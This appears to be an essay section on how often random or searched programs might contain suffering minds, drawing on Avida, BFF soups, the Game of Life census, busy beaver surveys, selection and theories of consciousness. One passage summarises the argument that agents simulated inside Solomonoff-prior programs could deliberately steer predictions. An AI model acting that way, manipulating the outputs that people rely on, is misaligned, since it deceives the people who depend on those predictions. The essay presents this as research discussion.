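*Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) tested every program of eight instructions. Of these 26<sup>8</sup> programs, or about 209 billion, 914 replicate, or one in 228 million. None of the 8 billion programs of seven instructions replicates. *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (Adami and C G, 2021) used the complete set of 36,171 replicators of nine instructions.

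| Instructions | Programs tested | Replicators | Per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6 and 7 | all 8.4 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | all 209 billion | 914 | 4.4 |
| 9 | all 5.43 trillion | 36,171 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 1 billion at random | 58 | 58 |
| 30 | 1 billion at random | 106 | 106 |
| 100 | 300 million at random | 17 | 57 |

Before the full count at length eight, Adami and LaBar had found six replicators in a random sample of a billion programs of that length. The true share would give 4.4 on average. Random sampling can therefore measure a share this small fairly well, if the sample is large enough and there is a test for what is being counted.

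All 914 replicators contain the instructions v, w and x. About 3 billion eight-instruction programs contain all three, but only one in 3.3 million of those replicates. The rest have the three instructions in an order that doesn't work, or lack a working loop.

The replicators are also bunched together. C G and colleagues linked any two that differ in a single instruction and found 41 clusters. Twenty of these contain only one program, while the four largest hold nearly three quarters of all the replicators. The clustering makes no difference to someone who draws each program independently, but a search that changes one instruction at a time may test many programs without finding a replicator and then find dozens.

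### Rarity and the information a task needs

Replicators make up about the same share of programs at 100 instructions as at 15, although there are about 10<sup>131</sup> times as many programs of 100 instructions as of seven. Adami and LaBar explain this with an imaginary language in which a string of letters copies itself if and only if it contains the word "origins". About one seven-letter string in 8 billion is that word. A string of 1,000 letters has 994 places where the word could start, so about one in 8 million contains it. Because the other letters can be anything, adding more of them doesn't make replicators rarer.

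Adami and LaBar measure the information a task needs as

*I* = −log<sub>26</sub>(replicators / all programs),

which gives the number of instructions that would have to be exactly right if the others didn't matter at all. In Avida, *I* is 5.9 at length eight, 5.1 at length 15, 4.9 at length 30 and 5.1 at length 100. In bits, the programs grow from 38 to 470 while the information stays between 23 and 28.

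Two effects cause the small changes in *I*. A longer program has more places to put the working part, as with "origins", so replicators become more common. But a longer program is also more likely to contain any instruction that would stop it from copying itself, wherever that instruction appears. Adami and LaBar suggest that this second effect is why the share falls again by length 100.

These results are consistent with the lower limit of 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, which doesn't shrink as programs get longer, but they also show that the true share can be far above such a limit. A single eight-instruction program corresponds to a share of one in 209 billion, and the measured share at length 15 is about 12,000 times that, a difference of 13 to 14 bits. Epstein and Levin's theorem allows for such a difference because its extra terms are small only compared with much longer descriptions.

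Because *I*, the amount of information that suffering needs, is calculated from the share, it can be used to predict *f* only if someone has already measured the share at another length or can find *I* in some other way. Researchers had counts for replication, but there is no count for suffering at any length, and the Avida results are no guide to whether a mind would need 30 bits of information, 30,000 or far more.

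The measurement also applies to only one instruction set. LaBar, Adami and Hintze note that the density of replicators depends on the instruction set, which Avida's developers have changed over the years. If one letter meant "copy the whole program", almost any string containing it might replicate.

### How the choice of bytes changes the share

*f* can change a great deal even if the language and program length stay the same. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, measured this at Google with 64-byte programs in a variant of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. Only a few of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and the others do nothing. A program reads and writes on the same string of bytes that contains it, so it can rewrite itself while it runs.

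The BFF system keeps a large collection of these programs, called a soup. It repeatedly picks two at random, joins them into a string of 128 bytes and runs the result up to a maximum number of steps. It then separates the two halves and returns them to the soup. A replicator in the first half overwrites the second half with a copy of itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) identified replicators by their takeover of the soup, so it could miss any that died out before taking over.

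Knierim and colleagues built a detector that tests one program at a time. It puts the program in front of 64 random bytes and runs the pair. It then moves whatever is in the second half to the front, adds new random bytes behind it and runs the pair again, for five rounds in all. If the program is a replicator, each round produces a working copy for the next. The detector repeats the procedure nine times with different random bytes and compares the final strings. The program's score, from 0 to 64, is roughly the number of bytes that survive in at least three of the nine. A score of 48 or more counts as replication, which allows for unused bytes that a replicator doesn't copy.

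Replication is much more clearly defined than suffering, but even this detector makes mistakes. One program that scores highly is a four-byte copying routine followed by two alternating byte values. Each run shifts the whole program by two places. Because the filler alternates, 56 of the 64 bytes still match. Further shifts would eventually destroy the copying routine, but five rounds are too few to show this. Knierim and colleagues report that almost any cutoff above 20 gives similar results, so such programs can't be common enough to matter much. A test for suffering could make similar errors, and nobody could correct them by running the program longer to see whether it keeps copying itself.

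With this detector, they tested a billion random programs for each of several ways of choosing the bytes.

| How each byte is chosen | Programs per replicator |
|---|---|
| All 256 values equally likely | 29 million |
| As often as BFF writes each value shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| A coin toss decides between an instruction and an idle byte | 450,000 |
| The same, but with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

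Replicators are about 300 times as common in the last row as in the first. The figure of 29 million is based on only about 34 replicators, so it could easily be off by a sixth, but that hardly affects the comparison. The same programs replicate in every row, and only the probability of each one coming up changes.

The coin toss helps because most byte values do nothing, so a program of evenly chosen bytes contains few working instructions. The value 64 helps specifically with copying because the two halves of the joined string are 64 bytes apart, and a program can use that number to set its reading and writing positions exactly one program apart.

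People who run random programs to find something useful have a reason to make working instructions more common, because idle programs waste their time. If suffering also requires many working instructions, that would raise *f* too. But adding the value 64 probably wouldn't, and choosing bytes that suit copying could make some other kind of program rarer. So the factor of 300 can't be applied to suffering, but it does mean that two people using the same language and program length can have very different values of *f*.

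In another experiment, Knierim and colleagues changed the programs gradually instead of drawing new ones. Each byte had a one in 200 chance of changing at each step, with all values equally likely, and finding a replicator took 950 million tests instead of 29 million. At any given step, a program was still equally likely to be any string of 64 bytes, so the average share of replicators was the same. The wait was longer because replicators came in runs, since a program that replicates at one step will probably still replicate at the next. If a search changed its programs gradually, someone who estimated *f* from the time until the first hazardous program appeared would therefore underestimate it.

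### Random patterns in the Game of Life

The largest search of this kind uses Conway's Game of Life, where a starting pattern of live and dead cells serves as the program. In 2015 Adam Goucher started Catagolue, an online census to which volunteers contribute computer time. *Catagolue/Snippet*, a page on the enthusiast-run encyclopedia LifeWiki, describes the standard procedure. Software fills a square of 16 by 16 cells at random, with each cell equally likely to be alive or dead, and leaves the rest of an infinite grid empty. It runs this pattern until the activity settles down, then identifies the objects that are left. Most are small patterns that stay still or repeat after a few generations.

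Published totals for the number of soups disagree.

| Source | Date | Soups |
|---|---|---|
| Brown, Karpovich and colleagues (2023), in *Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic* | December 2023 | more than 450 trillion |
| Catagolue (2024) | October 2024 | 307 trillion |
| Catagolue (2025) | March 2025 | 319 trillion |
| LifeWiki | June 2026 | 587 trillion |

The totals differ mainly because of a filter. *apgsearch v5.0*, posted by Goucher as apg in 2019, announced a version of the search program that runs soups on a graphics processor. This version sets aside any soup that soon settles into a pattern repeating every six generations or fewer, about 99.73 per cent of them, and fully analyses the rest. Catagolue counts filtered soups separately because they would distort its statistics on common objects, and the 319 trillion on its own page are the unfiltered ones. The 587 trillion combines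 both groups, according to LifeWiki's *Catagolue/Stats*. Brown and colleagues don't break down their figure. They also report more than 12 quadrillion objects, well above the 7.3 quadrillion in LifeWiki's later total, so they presumably included other kinds of soup, such as symmetric ones.

The soups that the filter removes should still count as searched for replicators. A pattern that repeats every six generations will do so forever, so a soup that has settled this way can't contain a working replicator. A soup with a growing replicator would keep changing or reach the edge of the simulated area, and in either case the filter would pass it on for full analysis.

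No replicator seems to have appeared in the census. LifeWiki's *apgsearch* lists the notable objects the search program has found, including oscillators, spaceships (patterns that travel across the grid) and puffers (which leave debris as they travel), but no replicators. This evidence is indirect, because the census sorts objects by how they move and grow, not by whether they copy themselves. Still, a replicator would grow conspicuously, and the search program reports unusual growth.

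People have built replicators in Life. LifeWiki's *Linear propagator* describes arguably the first explicit example, which Dave Greene published in 2013. The pattern has 290,096 live cells in a square almost 15 million cells wide, and takes about 237 million generations to make one copy.

#### The rule of three

In statistics, the rule of three puts an upper limit of about 3/*N* on the success rate after *N* trials without a success. If a share *f* of soups produce a replicator, the chance that none of *N* independent soups produces one is about *e*<sup>−*Nf*</sup>. When *f* is 3/*N*, this chance is *e*<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5 per cent, and it is smaller when *f* is higher. Finding no replicator in *N* soups therefore gives 95 per cent confidence that *f* is below about 3/*N*.

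The limit is about one in 196 trillion counting all 587 trillion soups, and about one in 106 trillion counting only the 319 trillion unfiltered ones. This difference of less than a factor of two matters little, because the share could be lower by many orders of magnitude.

The calculation doesn't depend on the number of possible soups (2<sup>256</sup>, or about 10<sup>77</sup>), just as the accuracy of an opinion poll hardly depends on the country's population.

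The rule can't distinguish a rare property from an impossible one. Someone who drew 100 million random Avida programs of eight instructions would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding no replicator. The rule would then correctly put the share below 30 per billion, as the true share is 4.4 per billion. Drawing 100 million programs of seven instructions would give the same limit, although no program of that length is a replicator.

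The rule also works only if the test detects every case. If the test detects only half of them, the limit doubles, and if it detects none, there is no limit. Nobody has examined the soups for suffering, so the 587 trillion runs put no limit on the share that contain it. Many people would be confident that a few still blocks and flickering lines don't suffer, but they would be relying on their views about minds rather than on the runs.

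#### How far a guess can be from the limit

The forum thread *Soup search results* (2020) includes estimates of the share for another pattern missing from the census, a spaceship made of two smaller moving parts called switch engines. One participant had worked backwards from the spaceship to construct a 16 by 16 soup that turns into it. That soup alone, with its rotations and reflections, gives a share of at least one in 10<sup>76</sup>. Another participant supposed that at least a trillion variants would also work, which raised the estimate to one in 10<sup>64</sup>.

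The second participant also estimated the odds another way. About one soup in a trillion had left a surviving pair of switch engines. To form the spaceship, the parts of a pair would need one particular arrangement out of perhaps 10,000 and one particular timing out of 1,000. Multiplying these gives odds of one in 10<sup>19</sup> (the post has 10<sup>16</sup>, apparently by mistake). The participant called the estimate painfully optimistic.

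The two estimates differ by 45 orders of magnitude, even though the participants knew the rules, had a working example and could recognize the spaceship on sight. The estimate of one in 10<sup>64</sup> is based on a single soup and a guess at how many others would also produce the spaceship. The estimate of one in 10<sup>19</sup> is based on parts that had already formed by chance. It is much more informative, but was possible only because the census had recorded those parts. No one has a similar list of the parts of suffering, or knows how often random programs produce them.

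#### Changing one rule

In Life, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three live neighbours. In a variant called HighLife, it also comes alive if it has six, which changes one of the 18 bits that specify the rule. HighLife has a small replicator that first copies itself after 12 generations and, according to LifeWiki, often arises from random soup. The two languages differ by a single bit, yet replicators turn up often in HighLife, while hundreds of trillions of trials in Life seem to have produced none. The theory of computation already showed that *f* depends on the language, but mostly with languages rigged to make the point. Nobody rigged HighLife by reserving half the soups for its replicator.

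It isn't clear how unusual HighLife is. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) asks whether a large fraction of cellular automata, the family of grid-based systems to which Life belongs, allow non-trivial self-replication, and leaves the question open. "Non-trivial" means that an object and its copies must be able to keep doing something after the copying, such as going through a repeating cycle. The paper suggests that there may be a series of increasingly strict definitions. Each would give a different share, so even replication is easy to count only once people agree on a definition.

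The limit of one in 196 trillion applies only to soups of 16 by 16 cells. Even in ordinary Life, a large enough soup would contain Greene's replicator somewhere, with enough empty space around it to work, so the share of soups that contain a replicator approaches 1 as the soups get larger.

### Every five-state Turing machine

The busy beaver problem has led to another complete survey of small programs. Counted as before, there are 24<sup>10</sup> (about 63 trillion) Turing machines with five states, so specifying one takes 46 bits. Many differ only in the names of their states, in swapping left and right, or in parts of the table that the machine never uses. Blanchard and colleagues left out such duplicates to get their list of 181,385,789 machines. An online collaboration announced in 2024 that it had determined whether each of these halts, and published the proof in 2025.

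About 48 million of these machines halt and 133 million run forever. About 127 million of those that run forever end up repeating the same steps, either in one place or while moving steadily along the tape. The rest needed more complicated arguments to prove that they never halt, and 13 needed individual proofs.

The machine that runs longest before halting takes 47,176,870 steps. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found it in 1989. Its steps carry out arithmetic on a single number, *n*, which starts at 0. If *n* is divisible by 3, the machine replaces it with (5*n* + 18)/3. If dividing *n* by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, the machine replaces it with (5*n* + 22)/3. If the remainder is 2, the machine halts. The numbers go 0, 6, 16, 34, 64 and up to 12,284, which leaves a remainder of 2. Nearly all the steps are spent moving back and forth along the tape to carry out these 14 replacements.

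This survey is the best evidence that the very smallest programs are harmless, because it left out no machine and set no time limit. We know what each machine eventually does, and the great majority halt or loop. But the proof is about halting, and looping doesn't rule out suffering in principle, since a simulated brain could repeat the same painful second forever. Suffering is implausible here because the machines behave so simply, and the proof contains no argument against the view that very simple systems can suffer a little. It also covers only machines that start on a tape of zeros, and a tape with data already on it is effectively a longer program.

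The six-state survey, which must cover about 2.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> machines, is unfinished. One obstacle is a machine called Antihydra, which researchers found in 2024. It starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, as in a series of coin tosses, so Antihydra almost certainly runs forever, but researchers had no way to prove this when they identified it.

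Every five-state machine that halts does so within about 47 million steps, but no practical step limit would be long enough for every six-state machine that halts. The Avida and BFF experiments used far shorter runs, since a program has to copy itself quickly to count as a replicator. If accidental hazards are slow for their size, experiments like these would miss them even with a perfect test for suffering.

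## How selection and filtering change the share

The replicator counts came from complete lists or random draws, so no program's result affected which one ran next. Practical searches rarely work this way, because a search that doesn't use its earlier results wastes nearly all its time.

Only the first generation of evolutionary programs is a random sample, though Altair counted later generations as random samples too. Later candidates are altered copies of the programs that scored best on a test, so the chance of running a given program depends on the test as well as on the original sampling distribution. The hazardous fraction *f* still describes later generations on average if the test is unrelated to suffering, but not otherwise.

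Selecting for one trait also changes the frequency of traits that tend to come with it. Breeders who chose hens for laying many eggs also got hens with brittle bones. A search could likewise make suffering common without anyone selecting for minds. A commenter on *Computation Hazards* left out this possibility, arguing that a search is either so selective that the hazard lies in selecting for simulations of people, or no more dangerous than brute force.

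### Thirty doublings

Suppose that a hazardous program leaves *r* times as many copies as a harmless one, on average, in each round. The odds of drawing a hazardous program then grow by a factor of *r* per round. With *f* at one in a billion and *r* at 2, the share grows like this:

| Round | Hazardous share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a billion |
| 10 | about 1 in a million |
| 20 | 0.1% |
| 25 | 3% |
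| 30 | 52% |
| 35 | 97% |

Someone who inspected a thousand programs in round 15 would have only about a 3 per cent chance of seeing a hazardous one, yet hazardous programs would be the majority by round 30. If *f* were a billion times smaller, selection would need only 30 more rounds to make up for it, while a blind search would need a billion times as many programs.

This assumes that the starting population includes a hazardous program. A population of a million has only a 0.1 per cent chance of including one. If it doesn't, copying can't increase the number of hazardous programs until a mutation produces one.

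Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, sets out a more general rule, which George Price published in 1972. Let *w* be a program's number of offspring, *w̄* the average of *w*, and *z* any property of the program. From one generation to the next,

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*/*w̄*, *z*) + average of (*z*′ − *z*) among the selected parents,

where *z*′ is the expected value of *z* among a parent's offspring. If *z* is 1 for a hazardous program and 0 for any other, the average of *z* is the hazardous share. The covariance is positive if hazardous programs score better than the rest, negative if they score worse, and zero if suffering makes no difference to the score.

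The second term covers mutation, which usually works against complicated traits. Suppose that suffering requires *k* instructions to be exactly right, and copying changes each instruction with a probability of 1 per cent. An offspring keeps the trait with probability 0.99<sup>*k*</sup>. Even if hazardous programs have twice as many offspring, their share grows only while 2 × 0.99<sup>*k*</sup> is above 1, so *k* can be at most 68. Copying destroys a trait that needs more instructions faster than selection can multiply it, unless the copying is more accurate or many different instructions would work.

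### Selection without a score

Programs can undergo selection even if nobody scores them. In *Computational Life*, 131,072 random programs repeatedly paired up and rewrote each other, with no rule that rewarded any of them. A program that happened to copy itself over its partner became more common because there were now two copies of it.

To detect a takeover without having to recognize replicators, the experimenters devised a measure called high-order entropy. It is the unpredictability of single bytes minus the compressed size of the whole soup, both in bits per byte. In a random soup, single bytes are as unpredictable as possible, at 8 bits each, but a compressor can't shrink the soup, so the difference is about 0. A soup full of copies of one program may contain a wide variety of bytes, but it compresses to almost nothing, so the difference is large. To compare mutation rates, they timed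 how long the measure took to reach 1.

They checked the measure by giving every byte in a run a label, which programs copied along with the byte. The soup started with about 8 million distinct labels. In a run without a takeover, the number levelled off at around 3 million. During a takeover it collapsed, because descendants of a few bytes filled the soup, and high-order entropy jumped at the same time.

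They then ran each of four set-ups a thousand times.

| Start | Rounds | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random programs and one handwritten replicator | 128 | 22% |
| Random programs, with mutation | 16,000 | about 40% |
| Random programs, no mutation, fixed pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |

The second row shows that a single replicator usually disappears before it can spread. Half the time it is the second program in its pair, and the first may overwrite it. If about a fifth of replicators survive, the 0.3 per cent in the first row suggests that at most one or two soups in a hundred started with a replicator. Most takeovers in the long runs must have begun with replicators that formed later. Since these runs produced takeovers at least as often without mutation, *Computational Life* concludes that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves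 and each other.

Later counts by Knierim and colleagues suggest that chance plays a larger part. Over 16,000 rounds, the soup contains about 2 billion programs, counting each one again every round. At their measured rate of one replicator per 29 million random programs, 2 billion independent draws would include about 70 replicators. The soup makes far fewer independent draws, since many programs change little between rounds. But rewriting also changes the mix of bytes, and programs drawn at random from the mix written shortly before a takeover are about 17 times as likely to be replicators. Self-modification may therefore work partly by making new programs more likely to be replicators, before there is any replicator to select.

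Selection never began in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, because no replicator appeared by itself in billions of executions. A handwritten replicator often filled the soup. The shortest one the experimenters managed to write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language.

A takeover also spreads the winning program's other traits. If the first successful replicator suffered while it ran, nearly every program in the soup would soon suffer too. The result might not last, because better copiers can displace the first ones. In runs that used the instructions of a real processor, the Z80, one kind of replicator often filled the grid before another kind, which copied whole blocks of memory, replaced it.

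### The one search known to have produced sufferers

Biological evolution is the only search known to have produced beings that suffer, and blind sampling couldn't have produced them. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a very rough estimate that between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup> creatures have lived on Earth. The upper figure is about 2<sup>133</sup>, so that many random trials would be enough to find a particular string of 133 bits. The human genome has about 6 billion bits. Many other genomes would also produce an animal that can suffer, but they would have to be extraordinarily common for blind trials to find one.

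Evolution found rare designs by moving between designs that already worked. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, gives the example of the proteins that detect red and green light, which are about 96 per cent similar. The green one is far too long to assemble from nothing by chance, but it is fairly easy to reach from the red one. Gyges compares ignoring such steps to claiming that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. Likewise, a tiny share *f* of suffering programs is reassuring if someone draws programs blindly, but much less so if a search can approach them step by step.

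#### What repeating it would cost

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing it would take to repeat the evolution of nervous systems. They assumed 10<sup>19</sup> living insects with 10<sup>5</sup> neurons each, then multiplied by ten to include other animals, which gives 10<sup>25</sup> neurons at any one time. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per simulated second. A realistic electrical model takes 1.2 million, and more detailed models take thousands of times more. To simulate a billion years of this evolution in one year, a computer would need to perform between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations a second, though the figures they list seem to put the low end nearer 10<sup>34</sup>. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 performed 10<sup>16</sup>, and they thought another century of Moore's law wouldn't close the gap.

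Their range for the whole year is 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> operations. That is at least ten million times Lloyd's figure for all computers up to about 2001, but a negligible fraction of the 10<sup>120</sup> operations available to the observable universe.

An engineer could probably search for intelligence more efficiently than evolution did. Evolution didn't select specifically for intelligence, much of its selection came from contests between parasites and immune systems, and it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and found no good way to narrow this down. But their figures leave out the work of simulating the animals' bodies and surroundings. An article on Robohub, a robotics site, estimated that simulating and testing just one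 candidate with a brain as complex as a human's would take around 0.1 exajoules, roughly a thousandth of the world's annual electricity use. A full search would need many candidates in each of many generations, and many attempts would fail.

These estimates are for reaching human-level intelligence. Suffering may have appeared much earlier, in which case a search could produce it for much less.

#### Why our existence doesn't reveal the success rate

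Evolution's success on Earth doesn't show that such searches usually succeed, as Shulman and Bostrom explain. If intelligence evolved on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life, every civilization would still find that evolution had succeeded on its own planet, just as it would if success were routine. We can infer from our existence that evolution can produce sufferers, but not how many planets a search would need.

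How much more it shows depends on an unsettled question about how observers should reason. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. Someone finds that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, she reasons as if she were picked at random from everyone who exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only one person in a hundred is after tails, so she considers heads a hundred times as likely as tails. The *self-indication assumption* adds that her existence favours hypotheses with more observers. Before she learns her room number, this makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads, so the two effects cancel and leave her with even odds.

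Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption strongly favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because more observers would then exist. This could outweigh even very strong biological evidence to the contrary, and Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people may find that objectionable. Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence is not evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, because every evolved civilization would observe that it exists. The evidence has to come from observations that an evolved civilization would not be certain to make.

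Complex behaviour has evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use separately from us. Our existence didn't depend on this, so it suggests that complex behaviour isn't extremely hard to evolve from a simple nervous system. It is weaker evidence about suffering. If the wormlike ancestor already had whatever suffering requires, humans and octopuses don't count as two separate cases. Nervous systems evolved only once among the ancestors of these animals, and that step could have taken extraordinary luck.

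The timing of intelligence on Earth is another clue, because it limits the number of very hard steps involved, though not how hard each one was. Suppose that intelligence required *n* hard steps in order, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Among the rare planets where all of them happened in time, the chance that the last one came before a given date is proportional to the date raised to the power *n*. Intelligence on Earth took roughly four fifths of the habitable period to appear. With seven hard steps, only 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or 21 per cent, of successful planets would have got there so early, and with hundreds of steps almost none would have. But a single step with odds of one in 10<sup>1000</sup> would still fit the timing.

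#### Suffering on the way

A search that repeated evolution to obtain one intelligent species would also simulate all the animals that came before it. Shulman and Bostrom expected testing the candidates to take the most computation, since this probably requires simulating how each brain develops, learns and thinks. Any suffering would also occur during this testing. Before farming began, fewer than ten million people were alive at a time, so insects outnumbered them by at least a trillion to one and had at least a million times as many neurons in total. If insects can suffer, most of the sufferers in a faithful replay would be animals the search was not meant to produce.

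Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, gives a reason someone might run many such replays. A superintelligence could simulate evolution on various kinds of planets to learn what kinds of extraterrestrials to expect. These simulations might include vast numbers of wild animals, most of which would die in pain soon after birth.

A search need not copy natural evolution that closely. Shulman and Bostrom thought it plausible that a good test of competence could take far fewer operations than an animal's whole life, and that an artificial environment would work better than a copy of nature. Such shortcuts would reduce suffering as well as computing time if they avoided simulating lives at all, but a shorter test that still relied on pain would mostly just shorten those lives.

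### Filtering by data

Solomonoff induction has no generations, but checking programs against data changes the share in the same way. The odds that a program contains a mind grow by the factor

*P*(data | program contains a mind) / *P*(data | program contains no mind).

If programs with minds correctly predict 30 binary observations, and the others get each one right half the time, the factor is 2<sup>30</sup>, the same as from 30 rounds of doubling.

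Data about people might favour programs with minds, while data about a swinging pendulum wouldn't. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes several kinds of program that could predict what a certain person will type next. One simulates the person and their surroundings, another the whole Earth, and a third the universe from the beginning. A fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Detailed enough versions of all four would contain the person who is typing. A program that only records how often people use each word would contain no people. It would do well on a short record of typing because it is short, but its mistakes add up as the record grows, and a longer program that makes fewer mistakes eventually outweighs it.

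The main worry in that post is that agents inside such programs might deliberately steer the predictions. Many of the objections it discusses are about whether the agents could succeed. One is that agents with different aims would cancel each other out. Even if those objections are right, the programs would contain just as many minds, and agents who fail to steer the predictions can still suffer.

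The post's estimate of how simple such universes can be matters more here. The shortest program it mentions for Conway's Game of Life takes 6 bytes. The estimate adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for reading out a prediction, for a total of 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000 to allow for error. The post's guess is that the data behind an important decision would contain at least a megabyte of information. Any program that accounted for all that data would have to be about a million bytes long, so the universe would add at most about 0.1 per cent to its length.

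The weakest figure is the 8 bytes for the starting pattern, enough to encode an 8-by-8 square of cells. The post supports it with a ten-cell pattern that grows forever and a twelve-cell replicator in HighLife. But a pattern can grow or replicate without having a mind, and the census of hundreds of trillions of larger random patterns in Life seems to have found no replicator. The 6-byte figure also depends on a language that happens to suit the Game of Life.

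Solomonoff induction ignores how long a program runs, but the post discusses an alternative, the *speed prior*, which also penalizes a program by the logarithm of its run time. That might reduce the weight of short programs that contain agents, because they have to run for a very long time before they predict anything well.

A filter also acts only after the programs have run. Suppose an operator runs 10<sup>12</sup> random programs and keeps those whose output matches a record of human behaviour. If one program in 10<sup>15</sup> is hazardous, the operator runs 0.001 hazardous programs on average, and would run the same number with any other filter. If none of the programs contains a mind, none of the kept programs will either. Filtering changes how much suffering occurs only if the operator then runs the kept programs for longer, copies them, or uses them to choose what to run next.

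### Particle filters and other Monte Carlo methods

*Particle filters*, which navigation systems use to estimate positions, copy the candidates that survive selection. A particle filter starts with, say, a thousand guesses about where a vehicle is. It moves each guess forward according to a model of how vehicles travel, gives more weight to those that fit the next sensor reading, and then draws a new set of a thousand from these guesses in proportion to their weights. Good guesses appear several times in the new set, and poor ones disappear.

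The guesses in a particle filter usually all run through the same model, so the share of them that contain a mind depends mainly on that model. A thousand guesses about a vehicle's position contain no minds, but a thousand detailed simulations of an unhappy person might all suffer from the start, and selection would only change which ones continued. A more efficient program might store the probabilities of various moods without simulating a person in any of them.

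Plain Monte Carlo sampling has no such feedback, so the programs it picks are still a blind sample. *Monte Carlo tree search*, which game-playing programs use, plays out possible sequences of moves and uses the results to spend more time on the promising ones. Tomasik imagines AIs in conflict using a greatly improved version to simulate many possible battles. If the fighters in those battles were detailed enough to suffer, the search would repeatedly simulate similar fighters in similar situations.

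### What present methods sample

The random weights of a new neural network are a blind sample. Gyges calls an untrained network the modern equivalent of drawing a mind at random, and says that such networks output either nothing or white noise. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis reported in 2018 that random weights strongly favour simple functions, so the outputs are less varied than Gyges suggests. One of their networks had seven inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1. There are 2<sup>128</sup> possible functions for such a network, so if all were equally likely, millions of draws would almost certainly produce no repeats. Instead, simple functions, such as always giving the same answer, came up repeatedly.

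A bias towards simple functions makes an untrained network unlikely to do anything elaborate, though this doesn't rule out suffering on views that attribute a little of it to very simple systems. The sample is also small, because a training run usually starts from one set of random weights. Everything after that is a directed search, in which each adjustment depends on the errors so far. The value of *f* for random weights therefore applies to the untrained network and is weak evidence about the trained one.

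Program search guided by language models is further from blind sampling. A language model trained largely on human writing and code proposes a program, a test scores it, and the best programs go back to the model as examples to improve. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) used millions of proposals, while its successor AlphaEvolve (2025) needed thousands. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, also from 2025, found a record arrangement of 26 circles in a square after about 150 proposals.

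These samples are tiny compared with the 10<sup>12</sup> or 10<sup>15</sup> programs in the earlier examples, but *N* can't be combined with an *f* measured on programs generated by coin tosses. Harris notes that a terabyte of memory can hold any of about 7 × 10<sup>2,408,239,965,311</sup> programs, and that nearly all of them crash or get stuck in a loop. A language model rarely generates programs like those, because it adapts the kinds of programs people write to the task it receives. For packing circles, it generates short geometric routines, which few people would suspect of suffering. Someone who asked the same system to improve a detailed simulation of a mouse's brain might get a hazardous program on the first try.

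## Which programs count: theories of consciousness, surveys and the balance of pain and pleasure

In one language, changing how the bytes of random programs were chosen made replicators about 300 times as common. Switching to a different theory of consciousness can change *f* from 0 to nearly 1, even for the same programs run on the same computer for the same number of steps. More measurement won't settle which value is right, because what to measure depends on the theory.

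Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, sort theories of consciousness by how detailed a description of a system must be to determine whether it is conscious. The least detailed description covers only behaviour, and the next covers the computations behind it. More detailed ones cover the physical causes inside the machine, the workings of a living body, and the body together with its surroundings. A program is a computation, so its code matters for theories at the second level. Theories at the more detailed levels may rule out a program regardless of its code.

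### Theories that require a particular architecture

Functionalists hold that a system is conscious if it performs the right computations, whatever it is made of. Most of them think those computations are elaborate. In global workspace theory, many specialized processes work in parallel and compete for attention, and the winner's information goes to all the others at once. In higher-order theories, a system must also represent its own mental states. In 2023, Patrick Butlin and colleagues used theories of this kind to draw up fourteen indicators of consciousness for AI systems. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) notes that they took functionalism as a working hypothesis. If functionalism is true, a system's architecture is evidence about whether it is conscious.

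People usually argue for functionalism by imagining that someone's neurons are replaced one by one with chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. The brain's organization stays the same, so the person acts and talks as before. If consciousness depended on biology, it would have to fade or vanish along the way without any change in the person's behavior. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, list this among the reasons experts gave for thinking that conscious computers are possible. Mallah (2014), in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, counters such arguments with the case of a partial brain, which loses parts instead of having them replaced. Consciousness must end at some point in that case too, so it can apparently fade in small steps.

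On these theories *f* is tiny but positive. Some programs have the required architecture, but a random program is very unlikely to have all the parts connected in the right way. The main difficulty with this approach is that the probability depends on how strictly one reads the theory. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues note in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) that there are fairly trivial ways to satisfy every theory they considered. Most of the theories were meant to explain human consciousness, and it is unclear how much of the human arrangement a machine would need.

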